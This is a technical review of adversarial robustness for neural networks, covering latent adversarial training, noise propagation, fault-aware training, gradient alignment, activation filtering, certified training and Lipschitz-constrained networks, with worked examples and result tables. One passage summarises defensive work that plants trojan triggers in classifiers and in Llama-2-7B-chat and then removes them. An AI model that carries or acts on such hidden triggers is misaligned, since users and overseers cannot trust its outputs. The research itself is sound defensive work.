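Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) adapts this idea to neural networks. Its measure, neuron coverage, is the share of hidden units that at least one test input activates above a threshold. DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and uses gradients to change an input until the networks give different outputs and a previously inactive unit activates. The difference in outputs reveals a likely error without a label for the new input. Retraining on such inputs raised accuracy by up to 3 percent.

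High coverage is a weak sign of thorough testing, though. In the original example network, the clean input (0.55, 0.50) activates both hidden units, so a single test gives full coverage at a threshold of zero. The FGSM input (0.60, 0.45) activates the same two units and adds nothing to coverage, but the network misclassifies it. Coverage only measures which units are active, so it doesn't detect the change in the size of one unit's activation that causes this misclassification.

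Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage on trained networks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated adversarial inputs with and without a term that rewards coverage. Test sets with higher coverage tended to expose fewer faults, contain images that looked less natural, and produce predictions concentrated in fewer classes.

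## Training aimed at the errors in hidden layers

Adversarial training perturbs only the input, so any stability it gives the hidden layers is a side effect. Other methods act on the hidden layers directly, by perturbing their activations during training, filtering their activations or penalising their gradients. These methods can reduce the activation errors that an attack causes, or the output error that results from a given activation error. They can also do neither and only mask the network's gradients. Most of the studies report accuracy rather than errors, so their results mean little unless the methods were tested against strong attacks.

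### Attacking the later layers directly

Kumari and colleagues wanted to know whether an adversarially trained network is also robust from the middle onwards. They cut the network at layer i into a first part h_i, which computes the activations, and a second part g_i, which turns them into logits:

f(x) = g_i(h_i(x))

They then ran PGD on g_i as if the activations were its input. This attack needs its own budget, which they based on the activation errors that ordinary adversarial inputs x′ cause:

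ε_i ∝ average over the test images of ‖h_i(x) − h_i(x′)‖∞

A measured budget has the advantage of scaling with the layer. If W1 in the example network becomes ten times larger and W2 ten times smaller, a fixed hidden budget allows only a tenth of the previous output error. A measured budget grows tenfold with the activations.

Adversarially trained networks were less accurate under these attacks on hidden layers than under attacks on the image. Their accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat when the attack targeted the last few layers. Kumari and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers remain highly vulnerable to small perturbations.

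The way they set the budget accounts for part of this result. The L∞ norm records the error of the most disturbed unit, but the budget then lets the attacker move every unit that far. In the original example network, FGSM with ε = 0.05 moves the first hidden unit by 0.20 and leaves the second unchanged. A hidden budget of 0.20 allows more:

```
                              activations       margin

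clean run                     (0.10, 1.05)       0.45
attack on the input           (0.30, 1.05)      −0.75
attack on the hidden layer    (0.30, 0.85)      −0.95
```

The only input that produces the last pair of activations is (0.50, 0.35). Its second number differs from the original value by 0.15, which is three times the input budget. In a layer with thousands of units, the hidden attacker's advantage could be much larger. Low accuracy under a hidden attack therefore doesn't mean that a permitted input could cause the same damage. Kumari and colleagues' Latent Attack, which searches for such inputs, was clearly stronger than PGD only on MNIST.

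They also estimated gains by adding random noise and measuring how much the output changed. Adversarial training lowered the gain of the whole network but had no consistent effect on the gain of the later parts. Similarly, in the example network's adversarial update, the first layer removed most of the error while the second layer's gain stayed at about 4.2. A network can be robust to input changes while its later layers remain sensitive, as long as the earlier layers pass on little of the error.

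### Training on two attacks at once

Latent adversarial training, as Kumari and colleagues designed it, starts from a network that has already had ordinary adversarial training. It continues for one to five epochs, and each training step has three parts:

1. Run PGD on a batch of images and calculate the loss on the attacked images.
2. Run the clean images as far as layer m, run PGD on the activations there within the hidden budget, and calculate the loss that results.
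3. Adjust the weights to lower a mixture of the two losses.

The mixture is

total loss = ω · loss under the input attack + (1 − ω) · loss under the hidden attack

The best value of ω on CIFAR-10 was 0.2, which gives the hidden attack four fifths of the weight.

In the original example network, training on the hidden attack alone gives nearly the same result as training on the input attack. One update on the activations (0.30, 0.85), with a learning rate of 0.1 and both layers free to change, raises the clean margin to 1.22 and the margin at (0.60, 0.45) to 0.87. The update on the attacked input gave 1.24 and 0.82. After either update, an attacker who can move both hidden activations by 0.20 still causes a misclassification, with a margin of about −0.2.

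Kumari and colleagues compared their method with further adversarial training and with a version that adds random noise to the hidden layer instead of attacking it. The table shows accuracy under 100-step PGD, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet classes grouped into nine larger classes.

| Data | Layer perturbed | Adversarial training (%) | With random hidden noise (%) | With hidden attack (%) |
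|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 46.19 | 46.41 | 53.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 22.21 | 21.86 | 26.41 |
| SVHN | 10 | 53.52 | 53.96 | 59.97 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 7 | 16.04 | 17.32 | 20.11 |
| MNIST | 2 | 92.92 | 92.16 | 93.31 |

The hidden attack helped on every dataset, though hardly at all on MNIST. Random noise in a hidden layer changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so the direction of the perturbation matters. Clean accuracy rose by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but fell from 91.83 to 89.86 percent on Restricted ImageNet.

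These results are for the best layer on each dataset, which tends to overstate how well the method works. The effect seems small on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under ten-step PGD was 53.84 percent for the best layer and 53.50 percent when the program picked one of four layers at random for each training step.

AutoAttack, a stronger attack than PGD, reduced the gain but did not remove it. Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 network kept 49.12 percent accuracy, about 4 points less than Kumari and colleagues reported. Madry and colleagues' network, which has the same design, kept 44.04 percent. The gain over that network was about 5 points, compared with a gain of about 7 points over further adversarial training under PGD. The gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy less than AutoAttack's gradient attacks did, to 58.20 percent, so there is no sign that the gain comes from masked gradients.

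The method also improved accuracy under attacks on hidden activations at most of the layers tested. This suggests that the later layers became less sensitive or that the margins widened. Kumari and colleagues did not report whether attacks on the image caused smaller activation errors after training, so it is unclear whether the earlier layers improved too.

TRADES, which targets the output error, improved on Madry and colleagues' result more than latent adversarial training did by controlling hidden layers. Its accuracy was about 4 points higher under AutoAttack, though about 3 points lower on clean inputs.

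### One gradient for several layers

Kumari and colleagues' method is expensive because it runs PGD twice in every training step. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, perturb hidden layers to make training cheaper. A program that computes the gradient at the input has to compute the gradient at every hidden layer on the way, so the hidden gradients cost nothing extra. Their method uses a single set of these gradients to perturb the input and two early layers together:

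δ_k = η · sign(g_k)

Here g_k is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations of layer k, and η is 8/255 at all three places. The network then trains on the loss from one run with all the perturbations applied.

To first order, the perturbations raise the loss by the sum of the products δ_k · g_k. Each product is η times the sum of the absolute values in g_k, so the increase is

η · Σ_k ‖g_k‖₁

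Training on the perturbed run therefore penalises large gradients at the chosen layers. If the gradient at a hidden layer is small, a small activation error there has little effect on the loss, so the penalty can reduce the effect of activation errors without reducing the errors themselves. After training, Park and Lee measured smaller gradients at the perturbed layers with this method than with the others they compared.

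They mainly wanted to prevent one-step training from collapsing. They argue that smaller gradients keep the loss nearly linear within the budget, so a single step finds nearly the worst change. Their derivation approximates the curvature of the loss by a product of gradients, which leaves out units that switch on within the budget. Those units are the reason FGSM misses a misclassification in the example network, so the experiments are better evidence than the derivation.

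Park and Lee trained the same WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with each method:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 84.86 | 48.65 | 383.2 |
| FGSM | 87.42 | 0.00 | 100.5 |
| FGSM from a random start | 90.76 | 0.44 | 99.7 |
| FGSM with a gradient alignment penalty | 82.88 | 46.22 | 297.9 |
| FGSM with hidden perturbations | 85.91 | 44.62 | 104.6 |

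The alignment penalty discourages the input gradient from changing direction within the budget. It gave higher robust accuracy than the hidden perturbations but took nearly three times as long. Hidden perturbations prevented the collapse for almost no extra time but scored 4 points lower than PGD training. The gap was about 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 2 on Tiny ImageNet.

The comparison with random starts makes the method look better than it is. Wong, Rice and Kolter's network, which also used random starts, reached 43.21 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, so the advantage over stopping training early may be only one or two percentage points.

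The choice of layers was critical. When Park and Lee perturbed two late layers instead of two early ones, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to zero. Perturbing all four layers gave 43.58 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy dropped to 81.41 percent. They conjecture that the early layers matter more because the part of the network from an early layer onwards includes the later layers too.

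Kumari and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result by attacking a fairly deep layer during training, but their networks also trained on images attacked with PGD, which already protected the early layers. The hidden-layer attack also needed multiple steps. When they replaced it with a single FGSM step, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 48.83 percent, less than 2 points higher than with further adversarial training.

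### Perturbations that build up over several passes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, leave the images clean and disturb the sums that enter the hidden units. Their program goes through each batch several times. On each backward pass it stores a perturbation r for each chosen layer, and on the next forward pass it adds this to the sums:

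new r = (1 − η) · old r + (ε/k) · g/‖g‖

The constant η controls how quickly old perturbations fade, ε is the total step size, k is the number of passes and g is the gradient at that layer. The program adjusts the weights on every pass, while the perturbations are still developing.

Liu and colleagues found that perturbing the first four layers of a VGG-16 worked better than perturbing all its layers. They explain this with a bound on the output error, in which an early perturbation passes through more weight matrices than a late one. But such a bound gives only the largest possible effect. Their experiments are more direct evidence for favoring early layers, although they used only FGSM to compare the layers.

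The main CIFAR-10 results, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 for the first two attacks, were:

| Training of the VGG-16 | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | BPDA (%) | Carlini-Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| PGD | 83.1 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Noise propagation | 91.7 | 28.9 | 43.5 | 48.1 |

BPDA attacks defences that contain steps without usable gradients by replacing those steps with smooth approximations when it calculates the gradient. Networks trained with noise propagation contain no such steps, because the program discards the stored perturbations after training. The BPDA test on these networks therefore amounts to an ordinary gradient attack of only five iterations.

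Under PGD, the network that Liu and colleagues trained with noise propagation was 12.5 points less accurate than the one trained on PGD, which contradicts their conclusion that noise propagation has a significant advantage under white-box attacks. The lowest result, 28.9 percent, is the figure to compare. Combining noise propagation with PGD training gave 44.3 percent under PGD, and adding noise propagation to TRADES raised its accuracy from 47.6 to 49.8 percent. These gains are small, and Liu and colleagues did not test them with AutoAttack.

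This study did measure activation errors, and found that activations changed less under PGD attacks and ordinary image corruptions after training with noise propagation. But it measured the change in raw activation values, so some of the reduction could come from the activations being smaller overall. Even if the whole reduction was real, robust accuracy was still lower than with PGD training.

Noise propagation did better against disturbances that weren't deliberate attacks. On images with blur, snow, noise and other corruptions, its error rate averaged 75.7 percent of the ordinary network's, compared with 98.1 percent for PGD training. Liu and colleagues also measured how far an image could move along 1,000 random directions before the predicted class changed. The smallest distance averaged 29.46 for the ordinary network, 42.23 after PGD training and 47.36 after noise propagation. Moving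 the decision boundary away in random directions evidently doesn't move it equally far in the direction an attacker would choose.

### Training with injected hardware faults

Random disturbances during training can work well when the possible errors are few. In *FAT*, Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020) train networks for chips on which a faulty circuit can leave a whole channel stuck at one value. The networks store weights and activations in very few bits, so each activation has only a few possible values. During training, the researchers set randomly chosen channels to one of these values, in one layer per epoch.

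They then tested every possible fault in which a single channel is stuck at one value. A network with one-bit weights and activations had 1,920 channels, each with two possible values, giving 3,840 faults. The worst fault reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50.83 percent after ordinary training but only to 81.26 percent after fault-aware training. Accuracy without faults was about 85 percent in both cases. For another network on ImageNet, fault-aware training raised accuracy under the worst fault from 22.80 to 49.92 percent.

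In Kumari and colleagues' tests, random noise in a hidden layer gave almost no protection against PGD, because random draws rarely come close to the worst direction. By contrast, when there are only a few thousand possible faults, random draws cover a large share of them. Training can't stop a circuit from failing, so the improvement from training with random faults presumably comes from later layers that depend less on any one channel, or from wider margins.

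Dropout of whole channels, a standard technique that sets random channels to zero during training, gave similar protection. Under the worst fault, it did slightly better than fault-aware training on four of five networks. For a different fault, which fixes one position in every channel, training on that fault did better than dropout on all three networks tested. With one-bit weights and two-bit activations, for example, worst-case accuracy was 86.55 percent, against 82.48 percent with dropout.

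### Failures that nobody included in the training

An attack on a hidden layer can produce activations that no permitted input could cause. This made Kumari and colleagues' measurements hard to interpret, but Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, consider it an advantage. They wanted to protect networks from failures that developers don't know about and so can't include in training. Perturbed activations might resemble those produced by inputs that trigger such failures, even if nobody can find the inputs.

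Their version attacks only the hidden layer:

minimise over the weights: the sum over examples of max L(g(h(x) + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here h is the part of the network before the attacked layer and g is the rest. To keep the activations plausible, Casper and colleagues clipped them to the range seen in the current batch of clean examples. They also tried adjusting the distance measure for differences in scale between units, but found no clear benefit.

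They first trained each network on data that planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong answer. They then trained it further on clean data with attacks on the input, attacks on a hidden layer or random perturbations of that layer. None of this further training used the triggers.

The image classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of its triggers were small patches added to the image, and four were natural features already present in some photographs. Casper and colleagues also tested 18 kinds of attack that they had kept out of training. They left FGSM and PGD out of this test because both resemble the attacks used in training.

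For each method, they tried several perturbation sizes and plotted the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy as a curve. Hidden attacks gave the best combinations in every image test, and improved the area under the curve by 68 percent more than input attacks did for the unfamiliar attacks and for the patch triggers, and by 1.5 percent more for the natural triggers. These percentages are relative gains in a summary of many runs, not percentage points of accuracy.

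Most of the training runs with input attacks made the ResNet-50 more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks. Casper and colleagues did see an improvement in some runs, and an earlier study by Kaufmann and colleagues had found that this training can help against the same attacks. The effect of this training seems to depend strongly on the perturbation size and the length of training.

The advantage of hidden attacks was much smaller for a language model that decides whether a text describes someone being injured. Words can't change gradually, so the "input" attack perturbed the lists of numbers that represent the words. The hidden attack perturbed the third layer of 24. Training with the hidden attack did 1.1 percent better than training with the input attack against adversarial texts written by people, and 1.0 percent better at removing triggers, again measured by area. Hidden attacks were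 not the best choice for every balance between clean and robust performance.

Casper and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-chat, which generates text instead of classifying it. Training with hidden attacks suppressed undesirable text at least as well as training with input attacks. Hidden attacks were better for removing triggers with one dataset and input attacks with the other, although the triggers were the same in both cases. In some runs, all three kinds of training made the model respond more strongly to its triggers.

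These experiments are good evidence that training on hidden attacks can help against inputs unlike any in the training data, at least for images. They don't include PGD or AutoAttack, so they provide little evidence about robustness within an L∞ budget. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trying several, and they report that the method is less predictable than training on input attacks and harder to set up. For the ResNet-50, the best place to perturb was just after the last residual block. In Park and Lee's networks, perturbing late layers instead of early ones left no robustness, but that test had a different aim and used a single gradient step.

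### Making gradients point along the activations

Other methods add no perturbation and instead change the relation between a layer's activations and its gradient. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, train a network so that the gradient of the loss at each chosen layer points in the same direction as the activations there. The training loss is

loss = loss on the class + Σ_i β_i · (1 − cos(F_i, ∇L_i))

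F_i stands for the activations at layer i, ∇L_i for the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, and β_i for the strength of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

If the cosine between the activations and the gradient of the loss is exactly 1, a small perturbation at right angles to the activations doesn't change the loss to first order. Lin and colleagues consider these perturbations the dangerous ones, because a perturbation along the activations only scales existing features up or down. This holds for a ReLU network without biases, where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number and leaves the class unchanged. In the original example network, the cosine between the input (0.55, 0.50) and the gradient of its loss is about −0.04, so nearly all of the gradient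 is at right angles to the input, and a small attack can change the class.

The argument does not cover larger perturbations, for which the first-order estimate can be wrong. The trained networks only partly had the intended property. With the penalty on the first three layers, the cosine averaged about 0.94 on the training images but only 0.52 to 0.54 on the test images.

Lin and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images that all the compared networks classified correctly without an attack. These are some of the results, as percentages still classified correctly:

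| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training | Gradient alignment | Denoising filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28 | 24.62 | 74.57 | 16.55 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.12 | 42.52 | 57.82 | 43.03 |
| Auto-PGD aimed at chosen classes | 0.00 | 28.04 | 19.35 | 29.34 |
| Square Attack | 8.13 | 27.90 | 57.25 | 28.20 |

Gradient alignment appears far more robust than PGD training under three of these attacks, but less robust when Auto-PGD targets chosen classes. Its accuracy drops from 74.57 to 19.35 percent under the targeted attack, which suggests that most of the apparent robustness came from misleading gradients that caused the weaker attacks to fail. Some of the protection may be real, since the same attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

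Across all the attacks in the paper, the lowest accuracy is 19.35 percent for the network trained with gradient alignment and 21.63 percent for the PGD-trained network. These results are not good evidence that aligning the gradients beats ordinary adversarial training. Lin and colleagues report accuracies of 86 to 88 percent under AutoAttack for every network, including the ordinary one. These figures can't be right, because AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, which left every network with a far lower accuracy. The PGD-trained network also has a lower accuracy under PGD than under Auto-PGD, which is odd and makes comparisons between the attacks less certain.

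### Filtering the activations

A filter inside the network can remove part of an activation error. Kumari and colleagues describe an early example, called feature denoising. They report that Xie and colleagues (2019) noticed that attacks make hidden activations noisy and added denoising blocks to the network.

Smoothing can reduce noise in activations, but it works better against random noise than against an attack. Averaging nine neighbouring activations cuts independent noise to about a third of its size. If an attacker can shift all nine equally, averaging doesn't reduce the error. Smoothing can also remove useful detail. When Lin and colleagues put denoising filters after the first two layers of their network, the activations suggested that the filters had weakened the signal along with the noise.

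The filters gave that network no consistent advantage over PGD training. With the filters, its accuracy was about a point higher when Auto-PGD aimed at chosen classes, but 8 points lower under ordinary PGD. An iterative variant of FGSM reduced its accuracy to 13.48 percent. The network was small, so the result is weak evidence of how well denoising works in larger ones.

MeanSparse, the filter in the RobustBench version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, removes small deviations from a channel's mean. This can block an error completely, but it can also hide the gradient. Suppose the original example network replaces its first hidden activation with a mean of 0.10 whenever the difference is below 0.15. The effect depends on the size of the attack:

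```
input                                  (0.58, 0.47)    (0.60, 0.45)

largest change to the input                0.03            0.05
first hidden unit before the filter        0.22            0.30
first hidden unit after the filter         0.10            0.30
margin without the filter                 −0.27           −0.75
margin with the filter                     0.45           −0.75
```

For the smaller change, the filter removes the entire activation error and therefore the output error, so the network correctly classifies an input it would otherwise get wrong. The larger change exceeds the threshold and still causes the misclassification.

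However, an attacker who uses FGSM with a budget of 0.05 won't find that larger change. Within the threshold, the filter's output stays constant, so the first hidden unit contributes nothing to the gradient. FGSM therefore uses only the second unit's gradient and lowers both inputs, which leaves a margin of 0.35. To find the misclassification, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the filter were absent and then test the resulting input on the filtered network.

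MeanSparse seems mainly to hide the gradient in Bartoldson and colleagues' network, because its small gain under AutoAttack disappeared when an attack worked around the hidden gradient.

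## Training with proven limits on the error

AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on a classifier's robust accuracy. A certificate, by contrast, proves that no change to a particular input within the perturbation budget alters the predicted class. To get one, a program calculates a lower limit on the margin over all changes within the budget. If that limit is positive, every attack within the budget must fail.

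For the example network's input (0.48, 0.52) with ε = 0.08, the misclassification that FGSM fails to find has a margin of −0.44. A valid lower limit on the margin can't be above −0.44, so this input can't be certified, however many attacks fail to change its predicted class.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a program finds a certificate. *LiST* (2026) notes that the true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under attack. A program may fail to find a certificate because the limit it calculates is too low, even when no misclassification exists. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can resist every small change even when there is no practical way to prove it.

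### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to calculate such a limit is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each number in the network with an interval that contains every value the number can take within the budget. If the inputs to a linear layer have centres c and half-widths r, the intervals after the layer have

centre = W·c + b

half-width = |W|·r

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. A ReLU then changes an interval from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Each hidden interval contains both the clean activation and every disturbed one, so it also limits the activation error.

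At the output, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines the goal as a lower limit on the correct logit minus each other logit. For the example input (0.55, 0.50), both hidden units stay on for any L∞ budget up to 0.025, and the calculation is:

```
first input:       0.55 ± ε
second input:      0.50 ± ε

hidden unit 1:     0.10 ± 4ε
hidden unit 2:     1.05 ± 2ε

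lowest margin:     −6·(0.10 + 4ε) + (1.05 − 2ε)  =  0.45 − 26ε
```

This is positive for ε below 0.0173. The true lowest margin is 0.45 − 24ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.01875. For ε between these two values, the network is robust at this input, but IBP can't prove it.

The gap arises because IBP allows both hidden units to take their worst values at once. The first unit is highest when the first input rises and the second falls, while the second unit is lowest when both inputs fall. Only the input (0.55, 0.50 − 2ε) produces both values, and its second coordinate has moved by twice the allowed amount.

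The overestimate can compound with depth. Suppose one layer computes the sum and the difference of two numbers, and the next layer does the same with the results. The output is twice the original numbers, so the half-width should double. IBP multiplies it by four, because it ignores that the sum and the difference depend on the same inputs. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

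### Linear relaxations

A method called CROWN keeps some of the dependence between units. Instead of two numbers per unit, it uses two linear functions, one that is never above the unit's activation and one that is never below it. An active ReLU is already linear, so only units that may switch on or off need an approximation. If the sum z entering such a unit can range from a negative l to a positive u, then

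α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The program substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until the margin's lower limit is a linear function of the inputs. Terms that depend on the same input can then cancel.

For the input (0.55, 0.50), the substitution gives −11x₁ + 13x₂, so the exact limit is 0.45 − 24ε. For (0.48, 0.52) with ε = 0.05, the first hidden unit may switch on, because its sum ranges from −0.28 to 0.12. Substituting the upper line, 0.3z + 0.084, gives a lowest margin of 0.28, which is again the true value, while IBP gives 0.18. In larger networks, the lines leave gaps at many units, so the result is usually not exact.

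IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. CROWN takes more. It needs l and u for each hidden layer before it can draw the lines there, so a full calculation repeats the backward substitution for every layer. Its successors also adjust α separately for each unit to raise the limit, which adds more computation.

The strongest verifiers combine linear bounds on the ReLU with branch and bound. They split the problem into one case where a chosen unit is on and another where it is off, then calculate a limit for each. That unit's ReLU is exactly linear in both cases, so enough splits give an exact answer, but each additional unit can double the number of cases. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allowed up to 600 seconds per image. Checking a whole test set took under 8 hours for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of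 8/255 and about 12 days for a 64 × 64 pixel version of ImageNet.

### Training on the worst case

Certified training includes the calculated limit on the error in the loss. For two classes, if m is the calculated lower limit on the margin, the cross-entropy loss becomes log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If the limit is valid, this loss is at least as large as the loss under the worst permitted attack. PGD training uses the loss under an attack found by gradient steps, which is at most the worst-case loss.

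One step of certified training on the example network, with ε = 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.1, raises the IBP limit from −0.85 to 0.73. The earlier adversarial update, which did not involve calculating a limit, raises it to 0.70. With a single hidden layer, the two kinds of training give nearly the same limit.

In deeper networks, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ greatly. De Palma trained seven-layer networks on PGD attacks and tried to certify the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the network had an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.26 percent on the full test set but a certified accuracy of 1.2 percent. At 8/255, the figures were 41.62 and 0.0 percent. The verifier had a time limit, so the low certified accuracies are evidence that the networks are hard to verify, but only weak evidence of how robust they are.

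Tighter limits do not train better networks on CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP, which tightens the limits by using linear bounds for part of the calculation, reached a certified accuracy of 53.97 percent at 2/255, compared with 56.18 percent for plain IBP. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to optimise. They also cite Mao and colleagues, who found that IBP training produces networks for which IBP's own limits are tighter.

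In De Palma's collection of results, CROWN-IBP beats IBP on TinyImageNet by 22.14 to 19.82 percent, even though its relaxation is tighter. Melis and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that tighter relaxations consistently do worse.

Training on IBP alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, so recent methods mix it with attacks. A method called MTL-IBP uses

loss = (1 − α) · loss under PGD + α · loss from IBP

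where α is now the weight of the IBP term. De Palma's settings for CIFAR-10 were α = 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so a very small share of IBP is enough to make a network verifiable at the smaller budget. SABR, another method, calculates intervals only for a small box around an attacked input. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper limit on the worst case, so the certificates have to come from a verifier after training.

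### Attacks inside the proven region

COLT, from *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses: Bridging the Gap* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020), combines certificates with latent adversarial training. It works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Calculate a region that contains every activation the layer can produce within the input budget.
2. Run PGD inside that region to find the activations that cause the largest loss in the later layers.
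3. Train the later layers on those activations while the earlier layers stay fixed.
4. Move to the next layer and repeat.

Kumari and colleagues' hidden budget can include activations that no permitted input produces and exclude some that a permitted input can produce. COLT's region is derived from the input budget and contains every activation that a permitted input can produce. In the example network with ε = 0.05, a budget like Kumari and colleagues' allowed the activations (0.30, 0.85). IBP gives a proven lower bound of 0.95 for the second unit, so an attack inside the IBP region gets no further than (0.30, 0.95), with a margin of −0.85. In a tighter region that accounts for the dependence between the units, an attack gets only as far as (0.30, 1.05), which is the true worst case.

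COLT's training doesn't itself produce certificates, since PGD can miss the worst point in the region. De Palma says COLT performs well when the allowed perturbations are small, and credits a later method, TAPS, with refining it. In COLT, the earlier layers receive no gradient from the attack. TAPS passes a gradient back to them, so the attack on the later layers also trains the earlier ones to produce a smaller or less harmful region.

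### Layers that can't enlarge an error

A designer can also limit each layer's gain. If a network has a known Lipschitz constant L, one ordinary run gives the margin and therefore a certificate. The formula is margin/(√2·L) for the Euclidean norm. For the L∞ norm, Brau and colleagues give margin/(2L), with L measured in that norm.

In L∞, a matrix's largest gain is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. This is 4 for both matrices in the example network, so the product bound is 16 and the proven budget is 0.45/32, or 0.0141. IBP gave a larger proven budget, 0.0173, because it calculates a separate limit for each unit.

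Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, keep the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of length 1, so that its spectral norm stays near 1. After each ordinary training step, they apply a second update:

W ← (1 + β)·W − β·W·Wᵀ·W

This update changes each singular value s to s·(1 + β − β·s²), which shrinks values above 1 and enlarges values between 0 and 1 if β is small. With β = 0.01, one update reduces the singular values of W1 in the example network from 2.83 and 1.41 to 2.63 and 1.40.

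Residual connections need a separate change, because adding a block's input to its output can also add their errors. Cisse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. They report that their networks resisted adversarial inputs better than ordinary networks did, without losing accuracy on clean inputs. However, a single correction per training step brings the matrices only near the target, so the method gives no strict limit on the Lipschitz constant, as Brau and colleagues note.

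Later designs enforce the limit exactly. Some compute each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula whose result always has a spectral norm of at most 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead update the weights within the set of orthogonal matrices, which preserve every vector's length. They replace convolutions with shifts of the activations to neighbouring positions, which also preserve length. This let them train networks with one to two billion parameters, and they report certified accuracy on ImageNet up to 8 percent higher than that of earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks. Their certificates are for Euclidean budgets, so these results aren't comparable with the L∞ figures for CIFAR-10.

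Training must also widen the margin. Brau and colleagues describe one loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − margin), which is zero once the certified radius is at least ε. According to *LiST*, a rigid limit on the gain often keeps a network from producing large enough margins. The approach is also hard to apply to vision transformers because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

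For a network trained without such limits, a local Lipschitz bound can certify a larger safe distance than the global one. Avant and Morgansen (2020), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, use the fact that some units stay off near a given input. At (0.48, 0.52), the example network's first hidden unit can't switch on until the input has moved a Euclidean distance of 0.028. The first layer's gain is at most 1.41 up to that distance and at most 2.83 for the rest of the movement. Bounding the two parts separately proves that the class can't change within a distance of 0.072. The global product bound gives only 0.058, and the nearest tie between classes is 0.087 away.

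*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) extends local bounds to whole networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16. It reports proven distances orders of magnitude larger than those from the global bound. Tighter local bounds improve the certificate without changing the network, so they can't make a fragile network robust.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

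The two best recent methods for ReLU networks both use distillation, in which a network learns to imitate a teacher, here a network trained on PGD attacks. De Palma's CC-Dist pulls the activations of the last hidden layer towards the teacher's, using a mixture of attacked activations and IBP limits. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, makes the output probabilities on attacked images resemble the teacher's on clean images and adds the IBP loss.

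The table compares them with plain IBP and with SortNet, an older network whose special layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in L∞. The PGD rows show AD-CERT's teachers, which share its seven-layer design. All figures are percentages.

| Budget | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | near 0 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | | 55.99 |
| 2/255 | SortNet | 67.72 | | 56.94 |
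| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.60 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 73.55 | 41.99 | near 0 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | | 35.28 |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | | 40.39 |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.52 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

The "near 0" entries are based on only ten images per network, and the verifier could not certify any of them within 1,000 seconds. The entries do agree with De Palma's test on 500 images.

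The differences between the best methods are too small to rank them reliably. Over six training runs at 8/255, CC-Dist averaged 35.05 percent with a confidence interval of ±0.5 points, which is wider than AD-CERT's lead. De Palma also tuned the settings on the test images, as is common in this field, so the figures would probably be slightly lower on new images.

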